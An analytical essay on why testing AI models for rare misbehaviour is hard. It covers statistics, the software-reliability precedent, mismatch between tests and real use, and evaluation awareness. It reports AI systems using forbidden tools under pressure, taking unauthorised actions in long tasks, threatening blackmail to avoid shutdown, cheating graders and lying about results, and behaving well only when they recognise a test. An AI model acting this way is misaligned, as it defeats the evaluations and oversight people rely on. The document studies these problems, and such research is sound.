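*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this correction, which dates from 1978, to turn a grader's raw score into an unbiased one. It estimates the grader's error rates from cases with known answers and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to adjust the threshold that the score has to meet, instead of the score itself.

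Grader errors make it hard to show that misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a developer wants to show that the misbehaviour rate *p* is below 0.1%, using a grader that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. The grader would flag 1.08% of runs if *p* were 0.1%, and 1.00% if the model never misbehaved. Distinguishing those rates by ordinary statistical standards takes about 100,000 runs, even if the developer knows the grader's error rates exactly, which nobody does. In a test of 3,000 runs with *p* at 0.1%, about 30 flags would be false and two or three would be real.

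Testers can remove a grader's false alarms by reading every run it flags, but this doesn't reveal the cases it missed. To find those, they have to read runs that the grader passed, where real cases are rarest, or plant known cases and hope that these resemble the unknown ones.

*ScopeBench* (2026) faces a similar problem in testing whether AI agents stay within the agreed limits of an assignment when they are under pressure to reach a goal. Software verifies some of the violations, and a language model judges the rest but flags too many. The benchmark therefore reports the verified violations as a lower bound next to the combined figure. It includes a rate corrected for the judge's errors only to show how much those errors matter. It computes confidence intervals by task, so that repeated runs of one task do not count as separate evidence.

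### What the tester believed beforehand

A likelihood ratio only changes the developer's prior odds. Kaur shows that if releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds on the unsafe rate were *O* before the test, the developer should release once the likelihood ratio falls to 1/(*L* × *O*).

With *L* = 100 and the rates of 0.1% and 0.05% again, a developer who starts with even odds needs 9,204 clean trials. One who starts at 10 to 1 against the unsafe rate needs 4,602, and one who starts at 10 to 1 in favour of it needs about 13,800. A developer who starts at 100 to 1 against it needs no test. So two honest people can agree on the test result and the arithmetic but disagree about whether to release the model. Someone who wants a particular answer can also get it by choosing the starting odds.

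A tester who starts with "no opinion" still faces the problem, because there are several ways to have no opinion. After 3,000 runs without misbehaviour, a tester who at first considered every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely should expect a rate of about 0.033%. Another standard choice, which puts more weight near the two extremes, gives 0.017%, and a third gives exactly zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general point that such supposedly neutral starting beliefs can lead to conflicting advice. It recommends stating openly what one already knows and using all of it.

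We can get some of that knowledge from earlier models of the same family for capabilities, but less for propensities, which have varied erratically from one model to the next.

### Tests that do find something

Long tests usually turn up some failures. Testers fix what they can and keep looking, and their concern shifts to kinds of failure they haven't seen yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) set out to bound the probability that the next run contains a new kind of failure.

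Biologists face the same question when they estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. The classic method, the Good–Turing estimate from 1953, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If 3,000 runs turned up 12 kinds of failure that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next run brings a new kind would be about 12 in 3,000, or 0.4%. But a developer will check this figure repeatedly and stop testing when it is low enough, and an error margin that is correct for one planned check is too narrow when the developer can choose when to stop.

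The method of Li and colleagues works like a series of bets. A gambler claims that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value *u*. The gambler wins a little money on every run without a new kind of failure and loses a large part of the total when one appears. If the claim is false, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler's chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the total after every run and accept the claim once the money has grown twentyfold, while keeping the 95% guarantee. A gambler who stakes the maximum every time reaches that total after about 3/*u* runs without a new kind of failure, which matches the rule of three. The actual method spreads its bets so that a new failure doesn't wipe out the money, and it needs somewhat more runs.

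On recorded sessions of real coding agents, this method gave tighter bounds than simple Good–Turing bounds, including one that made no allowance for repeated looks at the data. It depends on a rule for deciding when two failures are of the same kind, and a coarse rule makes the bound look better. The chance of a new kind of failure can also be low while familiar kinds are still common, so the developer needs to have dealt with the familiar ones. If that meant training the model further, the old runs no longer exactly describe the current model.

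### The precedent in safety-critical software

Engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. Airliner systems were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours, and by the 1980s many of them ran on software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long test without failures could show about whether software met such a requirement.

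They treated failures as random events with an unknown constant rate and started from near-complete ignorance about that rate. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is then *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). This is one half when *t* = *t*<sub>0</sub>, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours already observed. In the same way, 3,000 clean runs of an AI system give even odds that the next 3,000 will be clean, and a system that does 10 million runs a day completes 3,000 in 26 seconds.

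A strong prior belief can make up for too little testing, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that belief. To conclude that the median time to the next failure is a million hours after testing for only a thousand, someone has to believe in almost exactly that median before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini considered where such a belief might come from. One possible source is a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If it has produced ten good systems out of ten, and one starts out ignorant of its success rate, the chance that the eleventh is good is 11/12, which still leaves a large risk of disaster. Combining a good record with a failure-free test helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

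Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are fixed first. In one set of test data, total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated time to the next failure rose only from 289 to 1,054. Nearly twelve times the testing therefore gave less than four times the estimated time to failure. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

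The same year, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA by calculating how long the tests would take. If a system must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure has to be about ten billion hours. Testing a single copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Extrapolating from the rate at which testers find bugs did not help either. For six experimental programs, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

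Butler and Finelli also examined the usual workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But if they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicted. AI developers also assume independence if they multiply a model's rate of misbehaviour by the rate at which a separate monitor misses it. That assumption may be wrong, because an input that causes the model to err may cause the monitor to err too.

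The industry mostly responded by changing its requirements. Aviation guidance of the time set no numerical targets for software errors, because no method gave trustworthy numbers, and prescribed good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounted to certifying software by a method known to be insufficient. British nuclear guidelines capped the reliability credited to safety software at one failure in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while accepting that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

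In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini described objections from opposite sides. Some engineers thought that putting probabilities on design faults was self-delusion. Others cited their 1993 paper to defend existing practice, arguing that nobody should have to prove a number that nobody could prove. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that without probabilities nobody can argue about which practice gives more assurance. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what tests can show, saying that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

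The same budget buys more tests of an AI system than it did of a flight computer, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once on stored requests. In 1993, Butler and Finelli found that testing can establish very low failure rates when a system takes few inputs and testers can run each one quickly. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible for ordinary software too, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that the main doubt had moved to the test set-up and the *oracle*, the mechanism that decides whether each output was correct. In an AI test, the oracle is the grader. If there is a 1% chance that the grader cannot recognize some kind of misbehaviour at all, a clean result has at least a 1% chance however often the model misbehaves in that way. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot fall below about 0.01, even after a billion clean runs.

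## Why may a model behave differently in situations that were not tested?

The calculations for clean tests assumed that the tester draws situations at random from real use. Nobody can do that for an unreleased model, which has no users yet. Some developers replay the traffic of an earlier model, but most propensity tests use situations written for the test. If these differ from real use in a way that affects the model's behaviour, the arithmetic is still correct, but the result applies to the kind of situations in the test rather than to real use.

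### What changes between a test and real use

Suppose a developer tests an agent on short office exercises, and a shipping company then uses it to run its booking system. The testers wrote clear requests, but the company's staff write vague ones, change their minds, and sometimes paste in text from strangers that contains instructions. The testers also simulated only a few tools, while the company connects the agent to its email, customer records and bank. The scaffold changes too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that outsiders can build a model into any number of scaffolds, most of which the developer neither makes nor controls.

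In a simple test, an agent can usually reach its goal without breaking any rules. In real use, the goal and the rules can conflict, for instance when a customer needs a booking tonight and the only manager who can approve it has gone home. An agent that followed every approval rule in testing may never have had a reason to break one.

Small differences between situations can have large effects on a model's behavior. If AISI had added its extra sentence about scope to every scenario in the supply-chain exercise, it would probably have reported that GPT-6 Astra was much safer.

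A model can also be more likely to misbehave in a longer task, even if nothing else changes. If it has a 0.01% chance of taking a forbidden action at each step, it will do so in about 0.2% of test runs that last 20 steps and about 39% of real tasks that last 5,000 steps. This assumes that the chance per step stays constant, but it may grow as the task goes on.

### A worst case for the tester

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how badly a mismatch between tests and real use can mislead evaluators. The paper considers a model that behaves safely unless its input meets some condition. A test input meets the condition with probability ε, and an input in real use meets it with probability at least δ, which is larger than ε. One example is a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and bought by someone who lives where it snows. Another is a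 language model whose test set contains almost no abusive messages, although almost all the messages from some users are abusive.

The tester runs *m* tests, drawn at random from the test situations, and sees only the model's outputs. A *loss* between 0 and 1 scores how harmful each output is. *L* is the gap between the average loss when the condition holds and the average loss when it does not. The tester wants to estimate the average loss in real use. Srivastava proves that, for any method of estimating it, there is a model on which the average error is at least

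(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.

The proof compares two models. One is always safe, and the other behaves identically except when the condition holds. The chance that none of the *m* tests meets the condition is (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. In that case, both models produce the same outputs, so the tester has no basis for giving them different estimates. But their true losses in real use differ by at least δ*L*, so a single estimate must be wrong by at least δ*L*/2 for one of them. Srivastava's proof counts the errors more loosely, so the formula has a quarter instead of a half.

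Suppose that one in 100,000 test inputs (ε = 0.00001) and one in ten real inputs (δ = 0.1) meet the condition, and that the model causes the full harm whenever the condition is met and none otherwise (*L* = 1). After *m* = 10,000 tests, (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> is about 0.905, and the average error is at least about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The developer may need an estimate accurate to within a thousandth of a point. The two models compare as follows.

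| | Harmless model | Model with the hidden condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of misbehaviour in tests | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that 10,000 tests are all clean | 100% | 90.5% |
| Rate of misbehaviour in real use | 0 | 1 in 10 |
| Misbehaviours a day at 10 million runs a day | 0 | 1 million |

The same clean record therefore fits both a harmless model and one that fails in a tenth of real use. A developer who initially thought the two equally likely would lower the probability of the dangerous one only from 50% to about 47.5%. After 10,000 clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the test situations, but the dangerous model's failure rate in real use is more than 300 times higher.

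Running more of the same tests is an inefficient way to find the failure. A tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and no number is enough if the tests never include the condition. Changing the mix of tests helps far more, since about 300 tests would be enough if one in a hundred included the condition. Srivastava also notes that if the probability of every kind of situation differs by at most τ between tests and use, the mismatch adds an error of at most τ*L*. But a developer cannot directly measure τ for a model that nobody has used.

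The theorem is a worst-case result in a preprint, and Srivastava states that it does not imply that typical trained models hide such a condition. It also assumes that the unsafe model shows no sign of the problem outside the condition, but a real model might show milder versions of the behaviour in similar situations.

The result is also much weaker against a tester who chooses each test based on earlier answers. Srivastava's bound for that case is (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), about ten thousand times smaller in the example. Its proof scatters the condition at random over all inputs, so the condition is as rare in use as in tests. To get a large gap against such a tester, Srivastava has to assume something like a cryptographic lock, a condition that only someone with a secret key can bring about. That describes a deliberately built back door better than a habit picked up in training.

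### Pressure, and a forbidden tool with a milder name

For ordinary models, a more plausible condition is something like pressure, which testers can create. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models jobs in simulated workplaces. The jobs involved cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or *self-proliferation*, which covers an AI system copying itself, acquiring resources and evading control.

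In each scenario the model has two tools that would finish the job, one safe and one forbidden. Its instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error and a note that the fault is in the system behind it, not in the request. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

The researchers then sent up to twelve messages, each applying more pressure than the last and coming from someone at least as senior as the previous sender. The six kinds of pressure were deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the model's own future, offers of more power, and signs that nobody was checking. The benchmark applies each kind to 979 basic scenarios, which makes 5,874 test cases. A model's score is the share of cases in which it used the forbidden tool at any point. In a second version, the researchers gave that tool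 a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
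| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 3.6% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 3.7%. Under pressure, the rates rose to 12.2% and 77.8%. A developer who had tested the models only without pressure would have seen almost no difference between them.

The effect of the tool's name is harder to explain as a reasonable response to circumstances. o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers changed only the name. The model had apparently been reacting more to alarming words in the name than to the description of what the tool would do. Real tools rarely have names that make the danger obvious, so a tester who gives a dangerous tool an alarming name may measure a rate that is too low.

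Results also varied by subject. With the original names, o4-mini used the forbidden tool under pressure in 4.3% of the biology cases and 31.3% of the cybersecurity cases.

These percentages are poor estimates of how the models behave in ordinary work. The strongest messages describe deadlines less than an hour away or losses above 95%, and few workplaces combine such emergencies with a safe tool that never works. Some of the models may also have recognised the set-up as a test. Part of the rise may come from extra opportunities, since a single use of the forbidden tool counted and the full series allowed up to 156 turns, compared with 12 in the calm version. But for several models, most of the misuse came directly after a new message, before the model had tried the safe tool again, which suggests that the messages themselves mattered. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may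 behave quite differently. The study is better evidence that a model can have a low rate of misuse in calm conditions and a high one under pressure than it is of how any current product behaves.

### Asking a model what it would do

Building simulated workplaces is slow, so many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model will do. Relying on the answers means assuming that they carry over from the bare model to the model inside a scaffold (*scaffold-generalization*), and that behaviour carries over from one real situation to another (*situation-generalization*). Their paper focuses on scaffold-generalization, which they think researchers have neglected.

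A model that is about to be replaced illustrates the difference between asking a model about a situation and putting it in one. In a questionnaire, the model reads that it works at an AI company, that its weights will be retired tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself. It is then asked whether it will do so. An agent in the same position would receive a stream of office material, including a chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a new model version and a folder of deployment instructions. Nobody would tell it that it faced a moral choice, and it would have to work out from the email that the new version was its replacement.

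A model answering a questionnaire and a model working as an agent differ in their possible actions as much as in their inputs. The questionnaire allows only yes or no, while the agent can write code, send messages and combine many small steps that each look harmless. The agent also adjusts to the response it gets from its surroundings after every step. Its scaffold may give it a memory and prompt it to plan, which changes how it reaches a decision.

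Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several findings that make them doubt that a model's answers about hypothetical situations will match its behavior in real ones. Language models often change their responses when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different answers about the same hypothetical situation, at least one wrongly predicts what it would do. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out when they are built into agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard safety training to a model that had learned to misbehave, and it then behaved well in conversational tests but not in agentic ones.

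Standard safety training mostly relies on comparisons between short answers to short inputs, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect it to have the same weakness as the questionnaires. If they are right, a developer who uses short exchanges for both training and testing could miss the same behaviour in both.

PropensityBench partly tests whether models can predict their own behaviour. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios on average. Under pressure, the same models used it in 10.5% to 79.0% of cases. Knowing a rule therefore does not guarantee obeying it, but this doesn't establish that models mispredict themselves, because a model could correctly report a rule and also correctly predict that it would break it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on model behaviour,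 reports that several areas show a "knowing-doing gap" between what a model predicts and how it acts as an agent.

Testing a model as an agent doesn't remove the problem that its behaviour in one situation may not carry over to another. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) describes three interactive games that pose the same decisions within different stories, one of them medical. The experimenters gave three models ten different personas and ran 1,890 sessions. The story accounted for 5 to 31 times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. Attempts to recognise a persona in one game from its behaviour in another succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The personas were learning styles, not dangerous traits, so the result bears on dangerous conduct only by analogy. But a developer who gives a model a careful character and confirms it in one setting is relying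 on the kind of transfer that mostly failed here.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that scaffold-generalization is still an open empirical question. Their objection also applies to only one use of questionnaires, which can still measure other things, such as how well a model predicts human moral judgements.

### Failures that appeared only in long tasks

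All of this evidence comes from experiments, and a sceptic could say that the experimenters set out to find bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that arose while the company was using one of its own models. OpenAI had built the model to work by itself for very long periods and gave some staff monitored access to it. The model then took actions that its users had not authorised and that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

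The company attributes this largely to persistence. Earlier models that ran into a restriction would stop and return to the user, while this one often kept looking for another way to reach the goal. This made it good at hard research problems, but it also meant that a test designed for shorter tasks could end before any misconduct began. Some of the misconduct consisted of steps that each looked acceptable, so checking actions individually could miss it.

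OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions over long runs. This is a reason to doubt the earlier calculation's assumption that the chance per step is constant. If a model gradually forgets a user's restrictions, its thousandth step is more dangerous than its tenth, and a short test understates the danger by more than the difference in the number of steps suggests.

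OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It trained the model to keep track of instructions for longer and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt the session. It then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

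OpenAI does not report the number of sessions or incidents, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate. Its account is still strong evidence that pre-release tests can miss real misconduct, since a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own testing. OpenAI concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and now wants limited, monitored use after the tests and before wider access.

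### How far behaviour does carry over

A model's behaviour in one situation is some evidence of how it will behave in others. Models refuse harmful requests that never appeared in their training, and safety training could not work without this carry-over because, like testing, it uses a limited set of examples. The useful question is how much behaviour carries over, and when.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that a model's behavior can carry over well from one situation to another. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, who the werewolf was in a party game of hidden roles, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked 16 questions about the same unknown fact. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision,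 and some offered a bet at stated odds. They inferred one number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the questions and used that number to predict its other answers.

For the most capable models, the prediction method worked even for ways of asking, or areas, that had played no part in building it. Its predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in these models' choices, but were much less accurate for weaker models. So the strongest models' choices depended less on wording and more on a stable view of the case. If the same held for misconduct, models' behavior in untested situations would become more predictable as they improve.

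That assumption is doubtful, because the questions had no forbidden option and nothing tempted the models to break a rule. A model can also behave consistently and still behave badly. In PropensityBench, a model's general ability was almost unrelated to how often it used the forbidden tool (a correlation of about 0.10).

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, studied propensities directly, though mild ones: extraversion, risk aversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They trained a program to predict, from ratings of the skills a question demands, whether a model would answer it correctly. Adding ratings of how much the question calls on each propensity improved the program's predictions for 10 of 12 models on sets of questions not used to train it.

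The average gain was small, 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There was no reliable gain on question sets the program had already seen. Propensities therefore seem to help most on unfamiliar tasks, where a tester needs them, but they explain little of what happens there.

The same study shows how easily instructions can change a model's default tendency. Before the questions, the researchers added instructions that ranged from strongly encouraging a trait to strongly discouraging it. In most combinations of model and trait, the measured tendency followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. Companies that build products on a model routinely write such instructions, so a tendency that a developer measures without them may not hold in those products.

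PropensityBench also contains some evidence that the ranking of models is stable across conditions. When the forbidden tool gets a harmless-sounding name, the order of the twelve models by how often they used it under pressure hardly changes. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders, is about 0.93. The correlation between the rankings with and without pressure is about 0.64, and much of the disagreement comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash. So a test may be a fair guide to which of several models is safer in somewhat different conditions, even when it badly misjudges how often each will misbehave.

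Good behavior in tests also seems to carry over better when the tests come from real use. OpenAI reports that when it improved its long-running model on evaluations built from real incidents, the model behaved more safely in production. It published no figures and added other safeguards at about the same time, so the size of the effect is unclear.

A reliable ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two models. Showing that a model takes unauthorized action less than once in a million tasks requires knowing the rate itself, and none of these studies tested whether a very low rate of serious misconduct in one set of situations stays low in another.

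## What changes when a model can recognise a test?

In Srivastava's worst case, a model misbehaves only under a condition that is rare in tests and common in use. That condition can be real use itself. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. A model with this ability could break a rule in one real task out of fifty but never in a task it took for a test, so the tester would not see this frequent misbehaviour.

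Enough tests will reveal a behaviour that is merely rare. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more tests that it can recognise add almost no evidence about how it behaves the rest of the time.

### What a clean record is worth if the model may notice

Suppose a developer considers two possibilities for a new model. There is a 90% chance that it never misbehaves. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden habit, misbehaving in 2% of the situations it takes for real and in none that it takes for tests. Suppose also that it recognises 95% of tests. A model with the habit then takes one test in twenty for real and misbehaves in 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, of all tests. The chance that it gets through 1,000 tests without misbehaving is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of the habit is

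(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9) ≈ 0.04.

So the probability falls only from 10% to about 4%. If the model could not recognise tests, the habit would have produced about 20 cases in those 1,000 tests, and finding none would have almost ruled out the habit.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Probability of the habit after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to bring it down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
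| None | about 2 in 10 billion | 119 |
| 50% | 0.0005% | 239 |
| 95% | 3.9% | 2,397 |
| 99% | 8.3% | about 12,000 |
| All | 10% | no number is enough |

Even this table overstates the evidence from clean tests, because it assumes that the model recognises each test independently. Tests in one suite usually share software, simulated tools and a style of writing, so a sign that lets the model recognise one test may let it recognise them all. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the model recognises the whole suite and a 5% chance that it recognises none of it. Then 1,000 clean tests lower the probability of the habit from 10% to about 9.5%, and a million more would not lower it further.

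Kaur's general argument concerns a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. Whether the model is safe affects which strategy it adopts, and the strategy then determines the results of all the tests. By the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so the test results together cannot carry more information about the model's safety than the strategy does. Evidence from independent tests normally adds up, but here running more tests cannot raise the total above this limit. If safe and unsafe models both adopt the strategy of behaving well in tests, the results give no information about whether a model is safe.

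Kaur concedes that this does not prove that her limits on testing are tighter than she calculated. The cap also applies only to evidence that passes through the strategy, so it does not cover records of real use or tests that the model mistakes for real use.

Recognition also undermines the use of reference models to measure how good a test is. Kaur's imagined attack campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign multiplied the odds of safety by 9. Suppose the model under test recognises half of such campaigns and behaves like a safe model in those. The campaign now succeeds against only 50% of unsafe models of this kind, so its failure multiplies the odds by 1.8. A tester who had measured the 90% on a reference model that doesn't recognise the campaigns would still multiply the odds by 9.

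### How well models recognise tests

The first systematic measurement of whether models can recognise a test was *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, so people could also easily recognise the tests of that time.

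*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurement with 746 transcripts and 12 newer or comparable models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model scored best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. But scores are not comparable between the two studies, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 in the first and 0.76 in the second.

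The newer study's results also depended on choices unrelated to the models' awareness. Asking every model the same fixed set of questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, and every judge found Claude's transcripts the most lifelike.

Both studies measured a capability, since the researchers asked the models whether they were looking at a test. Whether a model considers this unprompted is a propensity, which researchers usually measure by searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experimental training run, studied by Apollo and OpenAI, in which the share of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training aimed at capabilities and did not teach the model to look for tests. Models in these experiments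 searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader required. An overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic also saw awareness increase steadily while training Claude Opus 4.5 with reinforcement learning, the same general kind of training.

The latest system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show the trend continuing. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In thezvi's judgment, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without putting it into words.

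Anthropic now uses a stricter measure, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through transcripts of automated audits and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of test awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the shares of transcripts that reached this score, which were 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These shares describe audits, which are full of odd situations that arouse suspicion, and not ordinary work. cheema's main objection is that the system card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't report how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model safer or more reckless.

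### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can say that it is in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, includes a case where a model noted that the environment was "a simulated eval" and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then guessed that the test called for the hazardous pour and carried it out.

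Across the benchmark, models tended to act more cautiously when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% of the others. But suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task may make a model both more suspicious and more careful. To find out whether suspicion itself affects behaviour, researchers have to raise or lower it while keeping the task the same.

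The simplest way to study how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies answers that models slant towards their own values. It added a note before each prompt telling the model that this was an evaluation of its behaviour. The slant shrank greatly in almost all the models, and more of the models mentioned a test in their reasoning.

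peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did the same with a *honeypot*, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. One added line, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the cheating of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 had also looked unusually honest on peralice's wider set of honeypots, where it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated, and a closer reading of the runs showed that it also lied about its solutions. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 and is unusual mainly in how it handles obvious traps. The result is tentative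 because the experiments took a couple of days and peralice tested the added line on the case most likely to show an effect.

Other experiments edit the model's written reasoning. Hobbhahn reports that deleting remarks about tests increased covert harmful behaviour and that inserting them reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) did something similar to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and found at most small effects on their answers. The results may differ because, in some models, the remarks are only a by-product of recognising a test, so deleting them leaves the recognition in place.

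Researchers can also change the recognition more directly, by *steering*. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that differs between test-like and real-looking situations, then strengthen or weaken it while the model works. Anthropic did this in July 2026 with a scenario in which Claude, as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to blackmail the executive, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that when the researchers switched off internal patterns for concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail too. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour may have come partly from knowing that it was in a test.

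That experiment concerns one scenario, and switching off the idea of fiction may change more than a model's suspicion. Another Anthropic experiment included a check on this. In automated audits of a newer model, weakening one pattern linked to tests moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random patterns had much smaller effects, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. With the pattern weakened, the model misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally does but less often than Sonnet 4.5, so the change did not turn a well-behaved model into a dangerous one.

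### What the model thinks the test is for

In the most direct comparison so far, models behaved less safely in a test than in real use, although the evidence above suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a test of whether agents respect warnings they come across with the same models in similar real situations. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

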